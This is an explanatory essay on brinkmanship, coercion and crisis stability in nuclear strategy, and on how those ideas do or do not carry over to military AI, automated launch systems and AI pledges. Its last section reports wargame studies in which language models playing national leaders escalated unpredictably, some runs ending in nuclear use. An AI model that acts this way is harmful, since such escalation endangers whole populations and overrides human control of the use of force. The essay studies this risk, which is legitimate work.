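# Brinkmanship, Coercion and Crisis Stability: Does Nuclear Strategy Apply to Military AI?

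## What nuclear strategists meant by brinkmanship, coercion and crisis stability

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states can use nuclear weapons for political ends without fighting a nuclear war. Most of its ideas date from the 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each acquiring the means to destroy the other. Civilians did much of the thinking, many of them economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Thomas Schelling, an economist, treated conflict as a kind of bargaining and asked how a state could gain by threatening a war it did not want. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist, reduced the choice between attacking and waiting to a few payoffs that a planner could compare.

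Officials and researchers now use this vocabulary for artificial intelligence (AI) when they write about deterring a rival's AI programme, first-mover advantages and strategic stability. To judge whether it fits AI, readers need to know what the original theory assumed about weapons, fear and time.

Nuclear strategists started from the idea that enemies have interests in common. In a war of extermination, one side's loss is the other's gain. But Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that in almost any other conflict, some outcomes are worse for both sides, and both would give something up to avoid them. In a labour dispute, for example, a union gains nothing by bankrupting the employer, and it may do best by threatening a strike that never takes place. A state can use military force in the same way, by holding it back and bargaining with it.

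### Deterrence, compellence and belief

Coercion means threatening harm to get another state to act as you wish. It includes deterrence, which aims to keep that state from starting something, and compellence, which aims to make it change what it is already doing or give something up. Schelling coined "compellence" because English had no convenient counterpart to "deterrence".

The difference is mostly in who has to move. Schelling illustrated it with two cars in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across a road has already made his threat, and the oncoming driver must decide whether to crash. An oncoming driver who wants the parked car out of the way has a harder job, because he must be going too fast to stop in time, yet leave the other driver long enough to start the engine and pull away.

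A state that tries to compel another needs a deadline, since without one "tomorrow never comes", and the deadline must leave the target time to comply but not to stall. The state must also say how much it wants, because a demand to "go back" leaves open how far, unlike "stop where you are". Often it has to start hurting the target and continue until the target gives way, so it must choose a kind of harm that it can itself bear for that long. Schelling's example is a landlord who wants a tenant out and turns off the water instead of sending in strong men.

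Both kinds of threat also need an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. A sentry demonstrates this every day by not shooting people who keep their distance. A state that demands a one-mile retreat has no such record, and the target may well suspect that it will demand a second mile. Giving in to such a demand is also conspicuous, because everyone can see a government withdraw its troops. When a government doesn't attack, outsiders can't tell whether a threat deterred it or it never planned to attack.

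Threats also differ in whether they rely on punishment or denial. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe punishment as a threat to hurt the attacker's country and denial as a threat to prevent the attack from succeeding. Missiles aimed at cities are a means of punishment, and an army dug in along a border is a means of denial. Threats of denial are more credible because a country under attack would want to defend itself even if it had made no threat. Punishment comes after the attack, when it no longer protects anything, and a nuclear-armed enemy would retaliate.

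The central puzzle of nuclear strategy was how to make a threat credible when the country making it would rather not carry it out. A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes punishment will follow if it does not comply. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. President Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. If Soviet forces overran Western Europe, an American president could answer with nuclear weapons and lose American cities, or hold back and lose only an ally. The Soviet leaders could work out which the president would prefer, so the American threat had little credibility.

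Ellsberg described the problem as a small game in a March 1959 lecture, which RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). The victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener then chooses whether to accept the outcome or punish. Every such threat is inherently somewhat implausible because punishing would also harm the threatener. Ellsberg listed four ways around this. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that Hitler appeared irrational because he was.

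Strategists use the term "tying hands" for making a threat believable by removing one's own freedom not to carry it out. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and an enemy who sees the fire must plan for that. American troops in Europe served partly as a "trip wire", since an invader could hardly avoid killing some of them and so bringing their country into the war. Handing the launch decision to a machine would be the most extreme form of tying hands. But Schelling doubted that a responsible government could make anyone believe it had bound itself to commit suicide. The other side would always expect it to reconsider and find a way to offer one more chance.

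### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's answer was to threaten a risk of war rather than war itself. A leader who would never choose to start a nuclear war may still be willing to do something that could start one. Forces on high alert can misread a radar echo, local commanders can panic, and a skirmish can grow in ways that neither government ordered. These dangers rise in a crisis, and a state that deepens the crisis exposes its opponent to them.

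This works because the final step is partly outside anyone's control. A government that says "we may retaliate or we may not, as we see fit" still controls the decision, and its opponent will guess that it would rather not retaliate. But if the government can truthfully say that even it cannot be sure what will happen, guessing its preferences no longer helps the opponent.

The usual illustration of brinkmanship has two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. One wants something from the other. He could threaten to jump, but the other climber need not take him seriously, because jumping would kill them both. Instead, he walks down towards the edge, where the footing is loose. He doesn't want to fall, but he might, and the rope would then take both of them. The other climber now has a reason to give in that doesn't depend on anyone being willing to die. Schelling described the brink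 of war as a curved slope that steepens irregularly, rather than a sharp edge where one can stand safely and look down, so neither the person on it nor the onlookers can tell how much danger the next step adds.

Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side backs down first. Schelling imagined its pure form as a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The owner starts the box and shows the enemy that the wheel will spin once a day, that a certain number will set off total war, and that nobody can switch the box off until the enemy complies. Real instruments are cruder, and include blockades, columns of troops sent down a disputed road, and small wars that might become large ones. On this view, even a force too weak to win a local battle has some use, because fighting at all makes a general war a little more likely.

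Strategists often describe the contest as a game of chicken. Two drivers race straight towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Let *v* be the value of winning, *c* the loss from giving way and *D* the loss from a crash. The first entry in each cell below is the payoff to the driver who chooses the row.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −*c*, *v* |
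| **Go straight** | *v*, −*c* | −*D*, −*D* |

A driver in chicken does best to swerve if the other will certainly go straight, and to go straight if the other will certainly swerve. Each driver therefore wants to be the one who visibly can no longer turn. Throwing the steering wheel out of the window works if the other driver sees it go and has not just done the same. But chicken leaves out the part that Schelling thought most important. Its drivers crash because both have chosen to go straight, whereas on the slippery slope disaster can come while both sides still hope to avoid it. Each side chooses how much of that danger to accept.

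### Critical risk

A short calculation gives the amount. Suppose that if a side stands firm there is a probability *p* of disaster, and that otherwise the opponent gives way. Standing firm is then worth, on average,

(1 − *p*)*v* − *pD*

while conceding costs *c* for certain. Standing firm is the better choice as long as

(1 − *p*)*v* − *pD* > −*c*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *v* + *c* > *p*(*v* + *D*), and so

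*p* < (*v* + *c*) / (*v* + *D*)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster a side will accept before it prefers to concede. Schelling derived the same threshold in a more compact form, 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is how much worse disaster is than yielding, divided by how much better getting one's way is than yielding.

A state that would gain 10 by prevailing, lose 10 by conceding and lose 1,000 in a disaster has a critical risk of 20/1,010, or about 2%. A rival that would suffer just as badly in a war but cares twice as much about the dispute, so that *v* and *c* are both 20, has a critical risk of 40/1,020, or about 3.9%. If the danger rises to 3%, the first state would rather concede, while the rival would rather hold on. The rival can therefore outlast its opponent without any advantage in weapons. This is why Schelling called brinkmanship a contest of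 nerve and why strategists look closely at which side has more at stake.

Arms can still matter by changing *D*. If the first state could halve its losses in a war, from 1,000 to 500, its critical risk would rise to 20/510, again about 3.9%. Some theorists argue for this reason that nuclear superiority brings bargaining power, but political scientists still dispute whether past crises show that nuclear blackmail (compellence for gain rather than self-defense) has worked.

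The arithmetic also explains why threatening a small chance of war can work better than threatening certain war. Any threat may fail for reasons unrelated to its size, such as a message that goes astray or a target that has lost control of its own forces. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 10%, success is worth 1 to the threatener, and disaster is worth −50 to each side. Under Schelling's formula, a threat of certain war is worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 50) = −4.1, so no sane government would make it. A threat that carries a 2% chance of war is just enough to move a target that can still respond, and it is worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 0.02 × 50) = 0.8.

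All of this rests on strong assumptions. Each side knows its own stakes but has to guess the other's, so a state with a critical risk of 2% has an incentive to act as if its limit were 4%. If both do so, and each expects the other to back down first, they can raise the risk past the point at which either would have stopped had it known the other's true limit. No one in a real crisis knows *p* either. Schelling acknowledged that a theory built on rational calculation might prove to be a good approximation of actual behaviour or a caricature of it.

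### Crisis stability and the second strike

Nuclear war can start by accident or out of fear, because a government that expects an attack may decide to strike first. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, showed how to think about it with three payoffs for each side: the value of no war, the value of striking first and the value of being the one struck. A government that strikes gets the strike-first payoff. A government that waits gets either peace or the worst outcome, depending on what its opponent does. Striking becomes the better choice once the probability of an enemy attack passes

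(no war − strike first) / (no war − struck first)

Ellsberg used the term "critical risk" for this threshold as well, but here it means how sure a government must be that an attack is coming before it prefers to attack first.

Suppose a government values no war at 0 and being struck at −100. If a surprise attack would destroy nearly all the enemy's missiles on the ground, the value of striking first might be −10. Striking first is then the better choice if the chance of an enemy attack is above a threshold of 10%, and an ambiguous blip on a warning screen could be enough to make it look sensible. If most of the enemy's missiles would survive and be fired back, the value of striking first might be −90, and the threshold rises to 90%. Once striking first is as bad as being struck, the threshold reaches 100%, and the government would wait even if it were certain that an attack was coming.

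Two nervous governments can increase each other's fear. Each knows that the other is also deciding whether to attack, and each may fear an attack that the other would launch only out of fear. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether this escalating fear could trap two players who were both rational and understood their situation. Ellsberg judged the interaction most significant when both sides' thresholds for attacking were low.

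More weapons can therefore leave a country less safe. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to station medium-range American missiles in Europe that would be slow to fire and kept at fixed, unprotected sites. A Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would do great damage in an American first strike. Suppose the missiles raise the Soviet loss from being struck first from 100 to 200, while the loss from striking first stays at 50. The Soviet threshold for striking first then falls from a 50% chance of an American attack to a 25% chance, so the missiles make a Soviet attack more likely.

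Ellsberg preferred weapons that an enemy could not destroy in one blow, such as bombers already in the air and missiles in submarines, in hardened silos or on mobile launchers. A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. When each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

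Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), if any nuclear attack would ruin the attacker, neither side has reason to strike first, but each also has little reason to believe the other's threat to do so. Brinkmanship offers a way around this problem by giving up some of the safety that MAD provides. A government manipulates the risk of war by alerting its forces, sending ships and troops into contact with the enemy's, and allowing events to become harder to control. This would create no pressure if both arsenals were completely protected against accident and misjudgement. Some strategists also noticed that states may feel freer to start smaller conflicts when all-out war looks plainly suicidal, which they called the stability-instability paradox.

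### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy wanted the missiles out, so his task was compellence. On 22 October he announced a naval "quarantine" to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He also made a deterrent threat, saying the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response".

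That sentence seemed inconsistent with American policy. Less than six months earlier, the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, had set out a doctrine of controlled and flexible response, but the president was now promising a full response to a single missile. Schelling thought the threat was more likely to be carried out on impulse than after reflection. He also thought that merely making it must have raised the chance that one explosion would lead to general war, since officials would have taken the words as policy.

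The quarantine was more cleverly designed. An air strike or an invasion would have killed Soviet soldiers at once and required a Soviet response. A line of ships hurt nobody on the first day and gave the Soviet government about forty-eight hours to decide whether its ships would seek a collision. This left Moscow with the last clear chance to avoid one. The Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back.

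Even so, two incidents occurred on 27 October that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had wanted. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters were exposed, fixed weapons, much like those Ellsberg had warned about two years earlier.

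The crisis fits the theory well: pressure rose in steps, both sides shared the danger, and the deal made it easier for one side to back down. It is weaker evidence that brinkmanship works, because both governments made concessions and nobody could observe what chance of war either would have accepted. Nor does the peaceful ending show that the danger was small. Schelling compared such risks to Russian roulette, where surviving one round is no reason to conclude that the game is safe.

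### What nuclear bargaining rested on

Five conditions run through these arguments.

1. **Both sides fear a shared disaster.** Without one, the rope between the climbers is missing and neither can frighten the other by moving downhill.
2. **A state can show its threat without using it up.** A government can test a missile or put it on parade, and the rest of the arsenal is as dangerous the next day.
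3. **The target can tell what the threatener demands, and the threatener will spare it if it complies.**
4. **Retaliation survives a first blow.** Otherwise each side has a reason to attack before the bargaining is over.
5. **Either side can raise the risk in steps**, with time between them for the other to think and retreat.

AI may fail to meet some or all of them. It is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, and armies use it for many purposes, including intelligence analysis, drones, cyber operations and advice to commanders. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that these applications vary too much to support a single conclusion about AI and deterrence, but that many share certain traits. They are opaque, and states have strong reasons to keep them secret, which makes it hard to threaten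 an opponent with them. Their speed can make a punishment more frightening but can also leave no time to halt it. If a state delegates decisions to software it cannot easily call back, or its opponent suspects that it has, a promise to spare the opponent if it complies loses credibility.

Demands are also harder to frame for AI than for nuclear weapons. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, points out that no comparable instrument would reveal that a rival had built a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at intellectual work. A state that wanted to forbid such a system would struggle to define the limit or to know when someone had crossed it. The shared disaster is also less obvious than it was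 after Hiroshima, since the effects of a general-purpose technology may take years or decades to spread through an economy and an army.

AI could either weaken or strengthen a state's ability to retaliate. The same essay describes how AI might find submarines and mobile missiles that now escape detection, and how it might equally protect them by filling the sea and the airwaves with decoys. Which effect prevails matters for every kind of military AI, because the states that lead in the technology also have nuclear weapons, and a dispute that begins over software could still become the kind of nuclear crisis Schelling described.

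## Nuclear threats carried out by machine

The most extreme way for a government to commit itself to carrying out a nuclear threat is to let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, although its designers intended it for a purpose other than commitment.

### What Perimeter did

In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to ride out a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. They expected enough missiles to survive in hardened silos, but a strike on Moscow might kill everyone authorized to order a launch and cut the communication lines needed to send the order.

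In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs the normal Soviet procedure from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. In peacetime the missile force was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If radars or satellites reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call with the country's top political and military leaders. They could then send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even after an explosion, the leaders could choose not to retaliate, for instance against a single warhead that might have been an accident.

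Perimeter was for the case in which nobody in Moscow could answer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe its sensors and its check on the leadership, and Podvig describes the reserve command post and its missiles. Together their accounts give five steps:

1. The preliminary command gave a reserve command post conditional authority to launch.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
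3. If the sensors registered one, the system checked for a working link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too, and launch authority passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
5. That officer could fire command missiles, which would broadcast the launch order in flight, straight to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

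Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket officer who spent his career on such systems, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. The bunkers were concrete spheres deep underground. According to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of duty officers there might have had to make the decision.

Specialists disagree about whether a person made the final decision to launch. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reported that a small team was there only to carry out mechanical procedures, and that the apparatus composed the launch order itself, including the unlock codes. Podvig's documents suggest otherwise. Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis and announced to the enemy, but the idea had too little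 support among the leadership and the system never ran that way. However, Podvig does not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had, and the Russian government has not clarified this. The commander of its rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but official sources disclose almost nothing about how it works, as Ryabikhin (2019) notes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*.

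On either account Perimeter was defensive. It could fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, so it could not help the Soviet Union take anything from another country. It probably also reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire at the first alarm, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival. The Soviet government kept the system secret, which would be odd if it were meant for bargaining. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", because the system could deter only an adversary who knew about it.

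Successive US presidents responded to the same danger by giving senior and mid-grade commanders conditional authority to launch, as Blair (2014) recounts. Soviet leaders found such advance delegation repugnant and turned to machinery instead.

### The same machine in an aggressor's hands

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, consider how an aggressor could use automation. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any country that came to Estonia's aid. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members promise under Article 5 of their treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. NATO governments would normally have good reason to doubt the threat, since carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation against Russia over a small neighbour.

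A leader can try to overcome that doubt by delegating launch authority to officers, staking a reputation on a public threat, or putting missiles on hair-trigger alert. In each case, a person must still choose to fire. A computer has no such choice unless its programmers gave it one. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who says a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

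The Estonian threat is hard to classify. It resembles deterrence because NATO has not yet intervened, but it also resembles compellence because NATO would have to give up a commitment it has already made. The threatener clearly wants to keep what it has just seized. Pakistan tried something similar in 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and sceptics of nuclear blackmail often cite the case.

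### Three experiments on a Russian invasion of Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument in three survey experiments, registering their predictions before collecting data. In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia.

The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 British adults. All of them first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops but did not mention nuclear weapons. About half then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack, and would make the final decision himself. The others read the same nuclear threat, except that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems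 detected the attack, and a computer would make the final decision. The researchers measured credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and effectiveness by asking whether Britain should join the attack.

In the working paper, Schwartz and Horowitz report that simply naming nuclear weapons had a large effect. After the ambiguous threat, 35% of respondents thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The journal version moves this comparison to an appendix and focuses on what automation adds to an explicit threat.

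Automating the threat added 12.3 percentage points to the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon. The share of respondents strongly opposed to NATO crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Automation also added over 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, it did not make Russia seem significantly more threatening or significantly change support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. They suspect that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion about as far as it would go.

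In the second experiment, conducted with about 1,060 adults in February 2024, the researchers dropped the sentences about who had the final say, because a real system might well include an override. The automated threat was again more credible. The effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction as before, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, put the second wording to 117 members of Parliament. Because the group was small, every MP read both nuclear threats, in random order. Their average estimates were:

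| | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Neither of the small gaps between the last two columns is statistically significant, but about nine percentage points fewer MPs supported crossing the line when the threat was automated. The journal article reports the same results as the working paper, with both credibility figures rounded to about 39%, except that its *p*-value for the nine-point drop is about .02 instead of about .01.

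Nine percentage points in a group of 117 is ten or eleven people. The size of automation's effect also depends on how support is measured. If MPs are divided into supporters and everyone else, support was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one, and automation accounts for most of that difference. On the full seven-point scale, making the threat explicit had the larger effect, moving the average by 0.39 points, while automating it moved the average by another 0.18.

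MPs also backed away from the automated threat even though they found it no more believable, which is odd. Under the critical risk model, a person whose stakes and estimate of disaster stay the same should make the same decision. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can reason or bargain with, and so preferred the limited loss from backing down to a risk they could not measure. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented robot threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. If the second explanation is right, automation helped the aggressor without making anyone more afraid.

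The public's answers raise a different difficulty, because automation made both of NATO's choices seem more dangerous. It raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by slightly more if it did not. Backing down therefore reduced the perceived danger by about as much as it did without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help the side making the threat, because the target would want to get out of danger. But that works only if giving in gets the machine switched off, and in their scenario it stays on to guard the conquered territory even if NATO complies by staying away.

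### Proving that nobody can stop it

The scenario told all the respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and established that the automated system was on. A real government would lack this assurance. The researchers included it to compare both threats in a strong form, and they accept that doubt could weaken the effect.

They suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by testing the system, announcing it publicly, or telling the target privately. A Soviet test shows how little observers may learn. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart and saw what looked like a routine exercise. Blair later learned from people who knew the system that the first missile was a command rocket, which had flown within radio range of Kazakhstan and ordered the second to fire. Even an observer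 who understood such a test would learn only that a missile could launch without a crew, not that no one could stop it. Specialists with access to retired Soviet officers still disagree about how automatic Perimeter was, so a government in a crisis could hardly expect to determine how automatic a rival's newest software is.

A programmer can secretly include an override that lets the president cancel an automated launch. Outsiders can see that a bridge has been burned, but they can't check whether the software contains an override. The threatener has good reason to include one, because it protects against a catastrophic error while the announcement may frighten the target just as much. A target that realizes this must again guess whether the president would allow the launch, which is the uncertainty automation was supposed to remove.

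Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the target need not be certain. If it gives the claim any chance of being true, the threat may gain some force. Suppose NATO puts the chance that Putin would fire at 5%, and the chance that a machine with no override would fire at 90%. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such a machine exists, the overall risk is

(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.22

That is more than four times the risk from Putin alone, and it could easily exceed what NATO would accept over Estonia. This is a good reply, but the MPs' answers don't support it. Although they had confirmation that the system was on, they gave almost the same estimate for the machine as for the threat without it. Perhaps they assumed the system had an override, or doubted that it would work as announced.

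A target that believes the machine will carry out the threat can try to disable it instead of giving in, by jamming its sensors, corrupting its software or cutting its communications. In the working paper, Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who had a way to hack a rival's nuclear command system used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. Sabotaging an automated system is especially dangerous because the system may register the sabotage as the attack it was built to answer. Loss of communication with Moscow, for example, was one of Perimeter's conditions for launch.

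The target could also install a machine of its own, and then neither driver in the game of chicken would have a steering wheel.

### The Petrov alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellites' visual images did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported a false alarm.

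Petrov thought that the Americans were unlikely to launch a surprise attack, and that if they did, they would send more than a few missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was unreliable. It had formally entered service only the previous December. A commission later found that the system's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov is widely known as the man who saved the world, and Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report of a real attack could have led the Soviet leaders to retaliate at once. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had apparently already been sent automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. Podvig thinks the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions. Blair, however, writes that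 the Soviet Union had followed the United States in planning to launch on warning. If so, Petrov's report mattered more. Podvig counters that launching on warning would have been extremely risky for the Soviet Union because it lacked the forward radars that would have given its leaders time to decide.

Human judgment still plays a large part in Podvig's version. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Soviet Far East was showing the equipment to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese missile attack appeared at every higher command centre, and officers called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the rocket forces. All but one recognised it as a mistake, whereas software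 that obeyed any order in the correct format would have complied at all of them.

On Podvig's account, the Soviet Union had two protections against a false alarm: officers who could disbelieve their screens, and a procedure that waited for bombs to explode. The machine in the Estonian scenario would have neither. It would have to launch on an early-warning reading alone, because its trigger would be conventional military action. NATO strike aircraft taking off produce no nuclear explosion for a sensor to confirm. An aggressor who wanted to coerce NATO in this way would therefore need a system much more prone to error than Perimeter was. Analysts at RAND worry even about Perimeter, and count a false indication from it among three main ways a nuclear war could begin inadvertently.

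Keeping an officer at the console may not be enough, because people tend to trust a computer's output over their own doubts, a tendency researchers call automation bias. An article from the Stanley Center, a peace and security foundation, notes that another officer in Petrov's place might have believed the system and reported an attack. Writing in War on the Rocks in 2024, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre added that AI systems often lack the understanding of context that made Petrov suspicious. That understanding also depends on having something to check the computer against. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the satellite system later removed its visual channel, arguing that highly qualified professionals had written the algorithm, while operators had less training and were subject to their emotions.

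Experts can also build their own fears into a program. Soviet intelligence used a computer model, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. The biased results contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

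### The case for an American Dead Hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", and they have since repeated the call. They argue that hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president less and less time to respond. An enemy might then believe it could destroy the American command system before anyone ordered retaliation. According to the AI Frontiers guest essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the time for decision was traditionally about 15 to 30 minutes, but a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon could cut it to under ten.

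This proposal has to be justified differently from the Estonian threat. Few people doubt that the United States would want to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own territory. Lowther and McGiffin worry that it might be unable to, and automation is meant to guarantee that it could.

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are otherwise optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, reply that accountable people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Others doubt that the machine would work. Nobody has fought a nuclear war with missiles on both sides, so it would have almost no real experience to learn from. Systems that learn from data are also harder to inspect than the fixed rules of a Soviet-era computer. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the automated flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading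 programs wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes. The stock market recovered, but a missile launch could not be undone. A short warning time makes this problem worse because it also leaves people less time to notice that the machine is wrong.

There are safer ways to deal with the shortage of time. If submarines and a few well-protected communication links can survive an attack, the president does not have to decide in six minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to appeal more to states that lack a secure second-strike capability, and those states may also have less reliable warning systems. According to Podvig, even under Perimeter the decision passed to someone else if the leadership was lost.

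The AI Frontiers essay doubts that any government would go further than that. It argues that political leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least willing to do so. Under Chinese rules, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The Soviet leadership's refusal to adopt the fully automatic mode also supports this view. Still, Soviet officials did propose that mode when they feared a decapitating strike, and much of the equipment already existed. A leader who was losing a war might judge the risk differently than in peacetime.

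### Pledges to keep people in control

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control over their use. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

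The AI Frontiers essay argues that the two presidents agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered doing otherwise. If so, they gave up little by agreeing, though each government can now hold the other to the statement. The statement is political and provides for no inspections. A state cannot easily prove to inspectors that its software will always wait for a person, just as it cannot easily prove to the target of an automated threat that its software has no override. Even if a person makes the final decision, a computer could still influence it through a false warning that a tired officer believes.

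Russia, the aggressor in all three experiments, has made no such pledge. Its nuclear doctrine has also moved closer to the scenario. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use if Russia received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way to it or its allies. A 2024 amendment added the massive launch or take-off of "air and space attack means", which would include aircraft. Podvig cautions that Russia may have published this language to make an attacker less certain of its response, and that its actual procedures have probably changed little since Soviet times.

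## Language models playing leaders in simulated nuclear crises

The automated launcher in the Estonian scenario followed a rule that people had written in advance. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to respond to prompts, can choose its own moves in a simulated crisis. Researchers have had such models play national leaders since at least 2024, because defence and foreign ministries are exploring them for intelligence analysis and contingency planning. The models may one day also advise a president on whether an enemy is bluffing.

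Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reported the first results in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, which tested five models. In each game, a single model played every country, according to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. A country could send messages, build trade links, mount a cyberattack, invade or launch a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

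Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario significantly affected those responses. Later papers sometimes overstate this by reporting that the models were significantly more aggressive.

### The rules of Payne's tournament

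In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. He wanted games long enough for players to build reputations and exploit them. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

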